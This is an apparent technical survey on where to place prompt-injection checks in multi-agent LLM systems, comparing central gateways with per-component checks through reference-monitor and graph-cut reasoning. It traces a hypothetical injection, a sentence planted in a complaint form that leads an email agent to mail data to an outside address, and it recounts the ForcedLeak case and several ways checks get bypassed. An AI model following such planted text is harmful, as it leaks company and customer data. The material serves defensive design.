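# Where to check the inputs of language-model agents: central gateways, per-component checks and how checks are bypassed

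## How text reaches a model in an agent system, and where it can be checked

A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model a task and lets it work on the task over many steps with tools such as a shell, a database or a mailbox. Text reaches the model from many sources besides the person who set the task. A web page, a customer's complaint or a message from another agent can contain a sentence that reads like an order, and the model may carry it out. Developers therefore put checks, which products often call guardrails, on the text that goes in and the actions that come out.

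These checks can run at one central gateway that traffic must pass through, or developers can attach many smaller checks to individual agents and tools. Which inputs does each arrangement cover, and how does each one fail? How much of the answer is based on measurement rather than on vendors' descriptions and reasoning about designs?

### The agent loop

Only the harness, the program surrounding the model, opens files or sends mail. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, step by step.

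The harness first builds the model's input, called the context. In Codex, this is a list of general instructions, definitions of the available tools, notes on permissions and the working directory, and, at the end, the user's message. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The harness sends the list to the model, which returns either a final answer or a proposed tool call, such as a command to print a file. If the model proposes a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the list and sends everything back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, possibly after hundreds of tool calls.

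Codex resends the whole conversation with each request, so a hostile sentence that enters at the third step is still in the model's input at the thirtieth, unless the harness has condensed the history to save room. Even the condensed version may include the sentence. Because the harness runs the tool calls, ordinary code can always refuse a call after the model proposes it and before it runs.

### Prompt injection

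Prompt injection is an attack that makes a model follow instructions in text it was only supposed to process. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model follows it.

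This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker without access to the system plants text where the system will read it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with the first systematic account of the indirect form and considers it more serious for deployed agents, which may read dozens of tool outputs per task. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) treats the problem as one of authority. The author of a web page may decide its content, and a tool provider may decide what data the tool returns, but neither role includes the right to set the agent's task.

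A language model can't simply ignore such text because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, and as David C points out, nothing in that operation separates instructions from data. Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, but parameterised queries largely solved it because a database engine handles commands and data separately.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give the point a mathematical form. Take some internal representation in the model and try to guess from it whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely beforehand, the best possible guesser errs with probability

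P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the representations of trusted and untrusted text lie. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap, so only complete separation brings the error down to zero. For raw word vectors the overlap is obvious: "the" gets the same vector in a system prompt and in a spam mail. For the deeper layers, where context has already shaped the representation, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove it, which makes this part of the argument weaker than it first looks. The theorem also rules out only a guarantee. It puts no number on how often an attack will work.

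Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activations. They then gave the models text written like a user's message but tagged as tool output. In three models the classifier put the probability of "user" at 79 to 88 percent, so style outweighed the tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with this confusion of roles, from 2 percent where it was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest.

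Models have become much harder to fool. Anthropic reported large gains in robustness for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, it reports, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. However, an attacker with access to a public web form can make more than 15 attempts. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that a Google scan of the public web found a 32 percent rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, but no signs of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

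### An example system

A company's support staff might use an assistant made of three agents. An orchestrator takes the employee's request and divides up the work, a database agent looks up customer records, and an email agent reads and sends mail. This setup is slightly ahead of common practice. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few connected their agents on purpose. The main exception was coding products in which an orchestrator hands sub-tasks to worker agents.

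The agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol. The application acts as the host and opens one client for each tool server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. But the host combines what all the servers return, so their outputs are not kept separate in the model's context.

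MCP has two standard ways of carrying messages, and a network gateway can intercept only one of them. The database agent in the example uses a remote server, and each message to it travels over the network as an HTTP request. The protocol copies some of the request's metadata into HTTP headers so that an intermediary can inspect and route the request without parsing the body. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) adds that the body remains the source of truth, so an intermediary that reads only the headers relies on a copy. The email agent uses a local server. Its client launches the server as a subprocess on the same machine and exchanges lines of text with it over the standard input and output streams (stdio), so nothing crosses the network between the agent and the server.

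Text enters the system through seven input channels:

1. User message: the employee's request to the orchestrator.
2. Retrieved document: a help article or company policy that the orchestrator's search step adds to the context.
3. Remote tool result: customer records from the database server.
4. Local tool result: incoming mail that the email server returns.
5. Tool description: the text with which each server explains its tools.
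6. Stored memory: notes that the orchestrator saved in earlier sessions.
7. Message from another agent: a task from the orchestrator, or a reply to it.

The harness puts tool descriptions in the context before any tool has run. They are easy to overlook because they look like configuration, but *APEX* (2026) includes this kind of metadata among the targets of recent attacks. Bolin mentions that an MCP server can change its list of tools during a conversation, so the model may later read a different description from the one somebody reviewed at installation.

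Memory poses a different problem because stored text can do harm long after it arrives. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested hostile entries in the memory of two agents and found no general decline in their effect after many harmless interactions. A check that runs only when text first arrives has one chance to catch such an entry, perhaps weeks before it does any damage.

### Four places for a check

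A check on user input tests what the employee types before it reaches the orchestrator. A model gateway sits between the agents and the model provider and tests requests to the model. A tool gateway sits between the agents and their tool servers. Per-component checks run inside the application. Each covers one agent, tool or step and is usually attached through a hook in the framework.

The table shows which points the text from each channel passes through before a model reads it. A "yes" means only that the text passes through that point. Whether the check there inspects the text depends on the product and its settings.

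| Input channel | User's entrance | Model gateway | Tool gateway | Component that could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. User message | Yes | Yes | No | Orchestrator |
| 2. Retrieved document | No | Yes | No | Orchestrator's search step |
| 3. Remote tool result | No | Yes | Yes | Database agent |
| 4. Local tool result | No | Yes | No | Email agent |
| 5. Tool description | No | Yes | Remote server only | Database agent, email agent |
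| 6. Stored memory | No | Yes | No | Orchestrator |
| 7. Message from another agent | No | Yes | No | Receiving agent |

In this table, the model gateway looks like the best place to check inputs if all three agents send their requests through it, since everything the harness gives the model has to go into a request. If a developer gives the email agent its own key and a direct connection to the provider, that agent's requests bypass the gateway, and the system no longer has what security engineers call complete mediation.

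A model gateway also cannot read some inputs even when it is set up correctly. Codex can use a web search tool that the provider's interface supplies. When the provider runs the search, the results enter the context on the provider's side, after the request has passed the gateway. Bolin also describes encrypted items, which hold the model's earlier reasoning or a condensed conversation. The harness sends them back with later requests, and a gateway can forward them but not inspect them.

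Of the three central options, the tool gateway has the narrowest view apart from the entrance. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) observe in *guardscope* that a control can evaluate only what passes through the point where it is placed, and they name local tool servers as one way around a gateway. One of the designs they analyse avoids this gap by routing local connections through the gateway too, but someone has to set up that routing.

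Per-component checks can in principle reach every channel, but a developer must attach each one, keep the copies consistent, and remember to add checks for each new agent. The developer also needs access to the component. For an agent whose internals the developer cannot instrument, such as one from an outside supplier, *MAS-Guard* (2026) instead checks what crosses the agent's boundary.

### One sentence on its way to the outbox

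Suppose an outsider fills in the company's public complaint form and adds a sentence asking for a copy of any summary to be sent to an address outside the company. The form saves the text as a customer record. No agent is running yet, and none of the four checks is applied.

On Monday an employee asks the assistant to summarise the week's complaints and mail the summary to the head of support. The check on user messages correctly lets this request through because it is harmless. The hostile sentence never passes through that check, so even a perfect filter on user messages alone would not stop it.

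The orchestrator passes the job to the database agent, which queries the remote server. The record comes back through the tool gateway, the first place the sentence can be checked. The next is a per-component check on the database agent's tool results. The harness then adds the record, still labeled as a tool result, to the context and sends it through the model gateway.

If the database agent includes the request in its summary, perhaps as "the customer would like a copy sent to this address", the orchestrator receives it in new words and from a new sender. The message stays inside the application, so it doesn't pass through the user's entrance or the tool gateway. A per-component check on messages between agents would receive it, and so would the model gateway when the orchestrator next calls its model. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that injections through messages between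 agents succeeded 31 percent of the time in its tests, and that input filters at the perimeter never inspect this traffic.

The orchestrator then instructs the email agent, whose harness puts the instruction in the user role, as it does with all tasks. The text passes through the model gateway again, and a check on the email agent's input could also test it. But the text now reads as a routine order to send a summary to two addresses, so the attack is much harder to spot here than in the raw record.

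Finally, the email agent proposes to send the mail. The call goes to the local server over stdio, so it bypasses the tool gateway. A check inside the email agent could still compare the recipients with a list, and so could a model gateway if it checks the model's responses as well as the requests. If the company had put the database on the local server and the mail on the remote one, the tool gateway would have received the outgoing mail but not the poisoned record.

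### Bypass, misclassification and checks on actions

A bypass occurs when the sentence reaches the database agent without passing through the check at the user's entrance or any other check. If the sentence does pass through the check at the model gateway, but the check misclassifies it as ordinary business, the failure is one of misclassification. These failures need largely different remedies, because a better classifier can't catch text that never reaches it.

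If a check examines a share c of hostile texts and stops a share r of those, then a share 1 − cr gets through. In a hypothetical system where the check examines half of the hostile texts and stops 95 percent of those, 52.5 percent get through. A perfect detector would lower this only to 50 percent, while sending the other half through the existing detector would lower it to 5 percent, assuming it detects them equally well. Published detection rates usually describe r, but a buyer also needs to know c.

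A well-placed check can also make the wrong decision. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's agent platform that researchers at the security firm Noma disclosed in September 2025. Much as in the example, hostile text from a web form sat in a customer record until an employee asked the agent to process it. The agent then sent data to a domain on the platform's list of trusted destinations. That domain had expired, and the researchers had re-registered it for about five dollars. The check let the traffic through because its list was out of date.

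The list of trusted destinations was a check on an action. Such checks test whether a proposed step is acceptable, whatever prompted it, whereas input checks are meant to catch hostile text before the model reads it. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) describes an action check that compares each proposed tool call with the user's task and blocks calls that do not contribute to it. Other action checks use fixed rules. O'Reilly argues for these on the grounds that an attacker can disguise an instruction in endless ways, but whether an invoice exceeds 50,000 dollars has a definite answer. David C also puts more weight on fixed limits to what a system can do than on keeping hostile text out. The theorem of Pant and colleagues does not apply where a mechanism outside the model controls which calls may run.

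Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommends assuming that whoever gets text into the context controls everything the model does next, including its tool calls. On that assumption, a rule about recipients still stops the company's complaints from being sent to an outside address, but it doesn't protect the head of support from a summary distorted by a hostile record, because that mail goes to the right person. Willison notes the same limit in a design that fixes the tool calls before the agent reads anything untrusted, where a hostile calendar entry can no longer change who receives the mail but can still corrupt the body. Rules on actions also need to be placed where those actions pass. In the example, a rule about recipients works inside the email agent but has no effect at the tool gateway, because the mail never goes through it.

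## What it takes for a check to cover every input: principles and earlier systems

When people who did not trust one another began to share a computer, computer scientists had to work out how to place a check that nothing could bypass. Designers of agent gateways now use much of the vocabulary from the solutions of the 1970s and 1980s, and operating systems have used those solutions long enough for us to see where they fail.

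### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted to process secret and unclassified material on the same computer, for users with different clearances. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported that on most commercial systems of the day a hostile user who could write programs could take control of the machine. Manufacturers had added protection rule by rule, and an intruder only had to find a flaw in one of the rules. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a running program to reach data, devices or other programs with a list of what the program's user may do. It has to meet three conditions:

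1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system always invokes it, even for the operating system's own programs.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test until they are sure that it is correct.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder turned the second condition into a general design principle, complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object. The rule applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal running, and the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier decision, because the authority behind that decision may have changed.

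Saltzer and Schroeder picture protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. In an agent system, a classifier that looks for injected instructions is the guard, while routing, network rules and control over keys form the wall. Improving the classifier does not help with inputs that can bypass it. Saltzer and Schroeder also explain that a gap in the wall can go unnoticed for years because normal use does not exercise improper paths. For example, an agent works just as well when its requests bypass the gateway.

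Today's monitors for agents meet Anderson's conditions unevenly. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a proxy between the agent and its tool server. The proxy runs as a separate process, so the agent cannot change the rules, and every tool call passes through it. The paper claims that the proxy meets all three conditions, but complete mediation depends on the assumption that the proxy is the only path to the tools. The email agent's local connection in the support assistant would break that assumption.

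The third condition, smallness, is harder for input checks to meet than for fixed rules. *Agenra* (2026) checks tool calls with a small core written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs about a program. *Tether* (2026) also uses Lean, and compiles a verified policy directly into its monitor. A comparable proof for a classifier of hostile text would require a formal definition of hostile text. *Agenra* also states what its proofs assume. A trusted retrieval tool can still return text that an attacker wrote, and the monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy. The old principles can therefore ensure that no input bypasses a check, but they cannot ensure that the check classifies each input correctly.

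*AgentBouncer* (2026) reuses earlier permission decisions, the kind of shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. It intercepts system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, while an agent's tools run. A language model judges the calls that a preset profile does not cover. *AgentBouncer* stores each verdict for the rest of the run and can extend a permission from one resource to everything under the same parent. A permission granted before the agent read a hostile page therefore remains valid afterwards, when the same access may serve a different purpose. Keeping verdicts for only one run limits this problem but does not remove it.

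### Coverage as a cut in a graph

Complete mediation can be described as a property of a graph. The graph has a node for every source of text, every component that handles text and every model, and an arrow wherever text can pass from one node to another. S is the set of sources that an attacker can write to, and M is the set of models. A gateway g gives complete mediation if every path from S to M runs through g. This can be tested by deleting g from the graph. If any path from S to M remains, mediation is incomplete, and that path shows where a check is missing.

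In the support assistant, deleting the tool gateway cuts off the database server's records and tool descriptions but leaves the paths from incoming mail, help articles and stored notes intact. The email agent's replies also carry text from incoming mail to the orchestrator's model, so one email can affect the inputs of two agents without passing through the tool gateway.

Deleting the model gateway has a much larger effect. If all three agents send their requests through it, no arrow into the model remains. The gateway is then a cut whatever S contains, so the company does not have to decide in advance which sources to distrust or maintain a list of them.

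The graph also shows how many checks the same coverage would take without a shared gateway. By Menger's theorem, the smallest number of intermediate nodes that separates S from M equals the largest number of paths between them that have no intermediate node in common. The assistant has three such paths:

- help article → orchestrator → model
- customer record → database agent → model
- incoming mail → email agent → model

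At least three checks are therefore necessary, and three are enough if each one runs where the agent's harness assembles the model's input. A hook on a single tool's results misses the agent's other inputs, so a developer who adds checks tool by tool needs more than three. Each new agent with its own connection to the model needs another check.

Some defences compute cuts of this kind while agents are running. *Airlock* (2026) uses them to contain an agent that has taken in tainted content. Its controller draws a graph of running calls, pending effects and the next steps that each agent's permissions allow, then looks for the minimum cut, which is the lowest-weight set of links to sever. The graph leaves out completed steps, so its size depends on current activity rather than the length of the run. *PACE* (2026) finds the minimum cut in an agent's flow graph in one pass, in time proportional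 to the graph's size. The paper also warns that the minimum cut is not always useful.

All these methods, like the coverage analysis by Toyoda and colleagues, depend on a complete list of paths. If the graph omits a path, a cut through it does not guarantee that inputs on that path are checked.

### What stops the model gateway from being a cut

Because applications normally deliver a model's input in a request, the model call is a nearly natural cut. Five conditions break it.

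| Condition | Effect on the graph | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| An agent holds its own key to the provider | A new arrow from the agent to the model | Keep the working key only at the gateway |
| The application calls a second model | A new model with its own incoming arrows | Route those requests through the gateway too |
| The provider runs a tool | A new source behind the gateway | Turn the tool off, or run an equivalent on the company's side |
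| The provider keeps the conversation | Old text reaches the model from a store behind the gateway | Send the full history with each request |
| The gateway leaves part of the request unread | None, because the text still crosses the gateway | Read that part, or refuse requests that contain it |

Direct keys have the best-developed remedies. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ranks three remedies for the similar case of a tool gateway. The weakest is a program that scans an agent's configuration and reports an error if the agent has built-in shell, file or web tools alongside the gateway. A stronger one places the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest keeps all secrets at the gateway. Agents use named placeholders, which the gateway replaces with the real secrets only after authorising the call. If a model provider's key were kept this way, an email agent could still connect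 directly to the provider, but it would get no answer without a working key.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) compares ways of forcing traffic through a check and ranks them by how little they depend on developers' discipline. It ranks hooks in the operating system's kernel first, because they intercept each network call. Where complete isolation is acceptable, it suggests a closed network environment in which the process can reach only the check. It ranks wrapper code last, for machines that offer neither option, and pairs it with an automatic code checker.

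Both operating-system methods cover all of a confined process's network traffic, but not files, shared memory or messages between processes on one machine. The email agent and its local server communicate through such messages, so network confinement alone would not force incoming mail through the tool gateway. Network confinement would be enough to force requests to a remote model through the model gateway, but a model running on the same machine would need a further measure.

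Second models are easy to overlook because they often do minor jobs, such as summarizing long emails or ranking search results. Suppose a small in-house model summarizes the mail before the email agent reads it, and only the summary passes through the gateway. A sentence planted by an attacker can shape the summary without appearing in it. The gateway then receives ordinary-looking text, and no classifier there can recover the original.

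Routing on the company's side doesn't help with tools that the provider runs, such as Codex's web search. Stored conversations also limit what the gateway can check. If the application sends only the newest message and a reference to the rest, the gateway checks each text only once, when it arrives. Its decision is in effect remembered, so if the company later tightens its rules, earlier text stays in the conversation under the old ones. Sending the full history lets the gateway check old text again, but requires more computation for every request.

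The only gap the graph does not show is a request that passes through the gateway without being fully read. The check may test only the latest user message and skip tool results, or the request may contain encrypted items, such as Codex's, that the gateway cannot read. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults allows only what somebody has explicitly approved, so a gateway that followed it would refuse anything it could not read. A company whose agents rely on encrypted items has to accept the gap or give up the feature.

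### The end-to-end argument

Even a gateway that receives every text may lack the information to judge it. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) similarly argued that a network can perform some functions completely and correctly only with the help of the applications at the two ends.

Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can protect every packet with a checksum, a short number computed from the data that reveals most errors, but errors on a disk or in a computer's memory can also damage the file. A careful program therefore has to read the finished copy back from the disk, compute its checksum and compare it with the original's. Once the program does this, the network's own checks reduce the number of retries but don't affect whether the result is correct.

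A similar failure occurred at MIT, where gateways connected several local networks and a checksum protected the data on each hop between them. Programmers assumed that this made the whole transfer reliable. But one faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data between its own buffers, where no checksum applied. The swaps corrupted source files of an operating system, and the files' owners had to correct them by hand from old printed listings.

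Text in an agent system also changes between checks, as the complaint did when the database agent summarized it. The checks before and after the summary could both work as designed and still let the meaning of the hostile sentence through.

To judge the sentence "send a copy to this address", a check needs its source, the employee's request and the identity of the agent reading it. The sentence is an attack if it comes from the complaint form and a normal instruction if the employee typed it. The tool gateway receives the record directly from the database server, so it has the source but not the employee's request. The model gateway receives the employee's request when the orchestrator calls its model. When the email agent calls its model, however, the gateway may receive only the orchestrator's instruction, in the user role, without the complaint or the employee's words.

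If the three agents share a key, the model gateway may also be unable to tell which one is calling. That matters because an instruction about recipients is routine for the email agent but suspicious for the database agent. Separate keys would solve this part of the problem. To preserve the text's origin, the harness would have to attach a label that stays with the text as it moves. This is called information-flow tracking. Both remedies require changes to the application, and one of the main attractions of a gateway is avoiding such changes.

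The end-to-end argument applies only partly to agent systems. A checksum identifies a damaged file almost decisively, but no comparable test exists for hostile instructions. In a file transfer, the programs at both ends also work towards the same result, whereas in an agent system the attacker tries to take over the model at the receiving end. Saltzer and colleagues recognise a similar exception when they accept encryption by the network as a way to stop a misbehaving application from sending out information, since the application can't be relied on to prevent this itself. In *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, Moors stresses trust as a criterion for choosing between a local and an end-to-end implementation.

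For an agent, the most suitable "end" is therefore the ordinary code of the harness. That code has access to the task, and a persuasive sentence does not change what it does. This holds only while the agent cannot edit the code or its settings, and a coding agent may be able to.

A shared check also treats everyone the same way. Saltzer and colleagues point out that a function in a common lower layer adds overhead for every application, including those that don't need it. A company-wide injection filter could also hinder a security team whose agent routinely reads phishing emails. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism supports the same objection. Under this principle, designers should minimise the machinery that all users depend on, because a mistake in it can harm all of them.

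### Central decisions and local enforcement

The choice between central and local checks involves two questions, where to decide on access and where to enforce the decision, and the answers can differ. *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2020, separates the two. In its design, a policy decision point decides whether to grant access, and a policy enforcement point opens or closes the connection accordingly. The enforcement point can be split in two, for example into a program on a laptop and a gateway in front of the resource.

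The company in the example could write its rule about email recipients once, on a central policy server, and have a hook in each agent query that server. This would avoid separate copies of the rule that could become inconsistent, but an agent whose developer forgot the hook would still skip the check. Each hook would also need a setting for whether to let the action through (fail open) or stop it (fail closed) when the server doesn't respond.

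*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes another way to combine local and central checks. Each agent has a small proxy beside it that applies local rules, such as removing personal data, and forwards calls to a central gateway for rules that concern several agents. This keeps local checks fast and lets the operator observe the whole system from one place.

NIST compares a checkpoint to airport security. Passengers go through screening and then mix freely in the boarding area, where everyone counts as trusted. The checkpoint cannot apply further rules to anything that has passed it, so NIST recommends keeping the trusted area behind it as small as possible. In the assistant, the area behind the tool gateway is large and includes the record, the summary, the orchestrator's instruction and the email agent. NIST's advice to move enforcement closer to the resource suggests checking inputs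 when the harness assembles a request, or at the model gateway just after that step.

### Bypass resistance against context

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, compares four places for enforcement in a specification for systems that intercept agents' actions. An SDK, or software development kit, here means checking code built into the agent's program. Vendor integration means a hook that the supplier of a hosted agent offers to its customers. A selection of the ratings looks like this:

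| Property | Gateway | SDK | Kernel monitor | Vendor integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must control | Network | Code | Host computer | Policy only |
| Resistance to bypass | High | Medium | Very high | Depends on vendor |
| Visibility of what an action means | High | Very high | Low | Depends on vendor |
| Available context | Limited | Full | None | Depends on vendor |
| Works for agents hosted by a vendor | No | No | No | Yes |

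These ratings are Errico's judgements about designs, not measurements. They also concern actions rather than inputs, because an AARM system intervenes after an injection has influenced the model and before a tool runs. The trade-off still applies to inputs, where moving a check away from the application makes it harder to bypass but deprives it of the information the application has.

The kernel monitor can catch every file access and network connection of a process, but it can't read encrypted traffic or tell that a particular connection is an email, so Errico does not accept it as sufficient on its own. A gateway does better, but it doesn't have the user's original request unless the application passes it along at the start of the session, as Errico recommends. If the gateway breaks down, tool calls stop. Developers can set an SDK to let the calls continue, but Errico advises against this.

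One of Errico's sample rules blocks email to outside addresses once a session has accessed personal data. It would stop the leak in the complaints example, but only if the component applying it receives information about both the data access and the email, which the tool gateway does not. Hooks in the database agent and the email agent could apply the rule if they shared a record of the session.

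Errico's specification classes the whole orchestration layer, including the agent framework and workflow code, as untrusted, yet it accepts an SDK that runs inside that layer as sufficient. The two positions are compatible if an injection changes only what the model proposes and leaves the surrounding code intact. That assumption is reasonable for many agents, but it requires trusting part of the orchestration layer.

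Newer designs try to reduce the trade-off. *Tether* runs an agent's commands in a layer that isolates their changes, traces their system calls and translates those calls into actions such as "read", "copy" or "upload". This recovers some of the meaning that a plain kernel monitor lacks.

*Kairos* (2026) isolates the agent and monitors all traffic entering or leaving it. Coverage therefore does not depend on which interface the agent uses, whereas a monitor on tool calls receives only the actions that the agent declares. *Kairos* concedes that its monitor can only approximate where incoming data came from, and that nobody can fully specify the user's intent in advance. The system therefore holds outgoing effects in a staging area and can release them later. This may prevent harm from a hijacked agent, but the model will still have read the hostile text.

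### Missing checks in the Linux kernel

The Linux Security Modules framework spreads authorization hooks through the Linux kernel to allow or block operations. The alternative is to intercept system calls at the kernel's boundary, much like a gateway. Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002), in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, say the hooks inside the kernel offer better security and speed, but make it harder to verify that every sensitive operation is covered.

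Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, tested whether authorization hooks completely mediated operations on important kernel data structures, using a tool that analyses source code without running it. They found several potential vulnerabilities and demonstrated that an attacker could exploit one of them. The hook framework's developers had put much effort into defining the hooks' interfaces but little into verifying that the hooks were in the right places.

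The problem persisted as the kernel grew. By 2019, it had hundreds of permission checks in millions of lines of code. That year, Zhang, Shen and colleagues presented another analysis tool, *PeX*, which looks for missing, inconsistent and redundant checks. In a typical case, a program could change a process's name by writing to a special file or by making a dedicated system call, but the kernel checked permissions only for the file write.

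Lu, Pakki and Wu (2019) reported 278 new missing-check bugs in Linux that could cause security problems. They submitted patches for all of them, and the maintainers accepted 151. Their tool looked for missing security checks in general, so the total includes more than missing authorization hooks.

These results are good evidence that skilled developers forget checks when an operation has several routes and each needs its own check, but they do not show how often this happens in agent systems. The assistant has only seven input channels, few enough for one person to map by hand. On the other hand, kernel researchers can analyse all the source code before it runs, while an agent may connect to an outside server whose list of tools changes during a conversation. A Linux permission check also has a definite right answer, whereas a hook that inspects text can be in the right place and still misclassify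 it.

### Web application firewalls

A web application firewall is closer to an agent gateway, since it inspects requests on their way to a web server. Its well-known weakness is that if the server also accepts connections at its own address, requests sent there bypass the firewall. Administrators prevent this by configuring the server to accept connections only from the firewall, or to require a credential that only the firewall holds.

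An agent with a direct connection to its model provider has the same graph, and keeping the provider's key at the gateway corresponds to the second repair. But an attacker can choose to connect directly to a web server, whereas an outsider who wants to reach the support assistant can choose only a channel, such as the complaint form or an email. The company's own connections determine which checks the text goes through. Bypass in an agent system is therefore more likely to begin with a mistake in those connections than with deliberate evasion. The web analogy is also of little use for content that originates behind the gateway, such as the results of a search that the model provider runs.

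### The arguments for gateways, local checks and layers

*aiAuthZ* and *Causality Laundering* both favour gateways because a manipulated agent cannot alter a check that runs in a separate process or on another machine. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that a single gateway is simpler to operate and audit, although it can become a bottleneck and its failure can affect every agent. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that if all traffic within a declared area must pass through a gateway, a missing log entry is evidence that no such traffic occurred. If developers have wrapped only some tools, an entry may be missing because nobody was recording, so investigators have to treat the other channels as unknown.

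However, a gateway controls only the traffic routed through it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* itself lists reasoning inside the model's context, memory reads and actions inside a code sandbox among the things an agent gateway cannot control. A model gateway would receive remembered text when the harness adds it to a request, but it would not control memory reads or actions in the sandbox.

The main argument for checks inside the application is that they can use context. Errico notes that an SDK can use the original request, the conversation and the contents of memory. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*, argue that every tool call and every message between models should be validated, so that one compromised component cannot spread its influence behind a trusted perimeter. Their survey states this as a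 principle and does not compare placements experimentally. The Linux studies are the strongest evidence against relying on such checks alone, because they show that developers fail to put them everywhere they are needed. Errico acknowledges that this can also happen with agents, since tools that developers add after the original installation may have no hook.

Errico recommends combining layers, for example an SDK for context, a gateway for common rules and a kernel monitor as a backstop. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* also argues for enforcement beyond the gateway, at the earliest points that the operator can trust. With checks in several places, text that avoids one may still go through another.

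How much layering helps depends on how different the layers are. Two checks that each miss 5 percent of hostile texts would together miss only 0.25 percent if their errors were independent. If both apply the same classifier to the same text, they still miss 5 percent. Layers can also share a gap in coverage. An incoming email passes through neither a check on user messages nor the tool gateway, so installing both leaves it unexamined. For the support assistant, a better pair is a model gateway and a fixed rule on recipients inside the email agent. The gateway receives nearly all the text the models read, and the rule can still stop the outgoing email when the gateway's classifier makes a mistake.

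## What current frameworks and gateways say they inspect

A model gateway receives nearly all the text that goes into an agent's model, but its checks may inspect only part of it. Vendors' documentation describes which parts are inspected, in some cases field by field. It is fairly good evidence of what the checks cover, especially where a vendor lists what its product skips, since vendors have no reason to invent gaps. It is poor evidence of how well the checks work on the text they inspect. It also goes out of date quickly. One gateway changed its rules on tool results during the second half of 2026.

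### The OpenAI Agents SDK

The Agents SDK is OpenAI's library for building agents, and its guardrails are per-component checks that a developer attaches to an agent or a tool. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gave three rules in November 2026 for when they run:

- An input guardrail runs only if its agent is the first in the chain.
- An output guardrail runs only if its agent produces the final output.
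- A tool guardrail runs only on the function tools to which the developer has attached it.

OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the guide to the JavaScript version of the SDK, said in March 2026 that input guardrails are meant for user input. It also limited tool guardrails to functions that the developer defines with the SDK's `tool()` function. These guardrails don't work on hosted tools, which OpenAI runs on its own servers, or on the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying patches.

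Suppose the company builds its support assistant with this SDK and connects the three agents by handoffs, in which one agent turns the conversation over to another. The orchestrator comes first, so its input guardrail reads the employee's request. Any input guardrails on the database and email agents never run. This mistake is easy to miss in testing, because a developer who tests the email agent alone makes it the first agent, and its guardrail then runs.

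The hostile complaint then arrives as a tool result. The assistant gets its tools from MCP servers and does not define them with `tool()`, so on a plain reading of the guide, no tool guardrail applies to them. To check the complaint, the developer would have to wrap the record lookup in a function tool and attach a guardrail to its output. OpenAI's November guide supports this reading because it recommends human approval, not tool guardrails, for sensitive MCP actions.

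The output guardrail doesn't help either. It checks the final message of the run, which is a short confirmation to the employee that the summary has gone out. By then, the agent has already sent the email as the arguments of a tool call.

Human approval covers more tool calls. If a tool requires approval, the run pauses before the tool executes, even when the call comes after a handoff or from an agent nested inside another. The person approving the email could notice the outside address, but someone then has to check every email. OpenAI also advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

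The orchestrator could instead keep control and call the other agents as tools. Neither guide says whether an agent called this way counts as the first agent of its own run, so a developer would have to test this.

Even the employee's message isn't always checked before the agent acts. By default, an input guardrail runs in parallel with the model to save time, and OpenAI warns that the model may already have run tools by the time the guardrail triggers. If the guardrail needs two seconds and the agent makes its first tool call after one, the call goes ahead before the guardrail can halt the run. This does little harm if the call looks up a record, but a sent email can't be recalled. Setting `runInParallel: false` makes the model wait for the guardrail to finish.

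### Amazon Bedrock's guardrails

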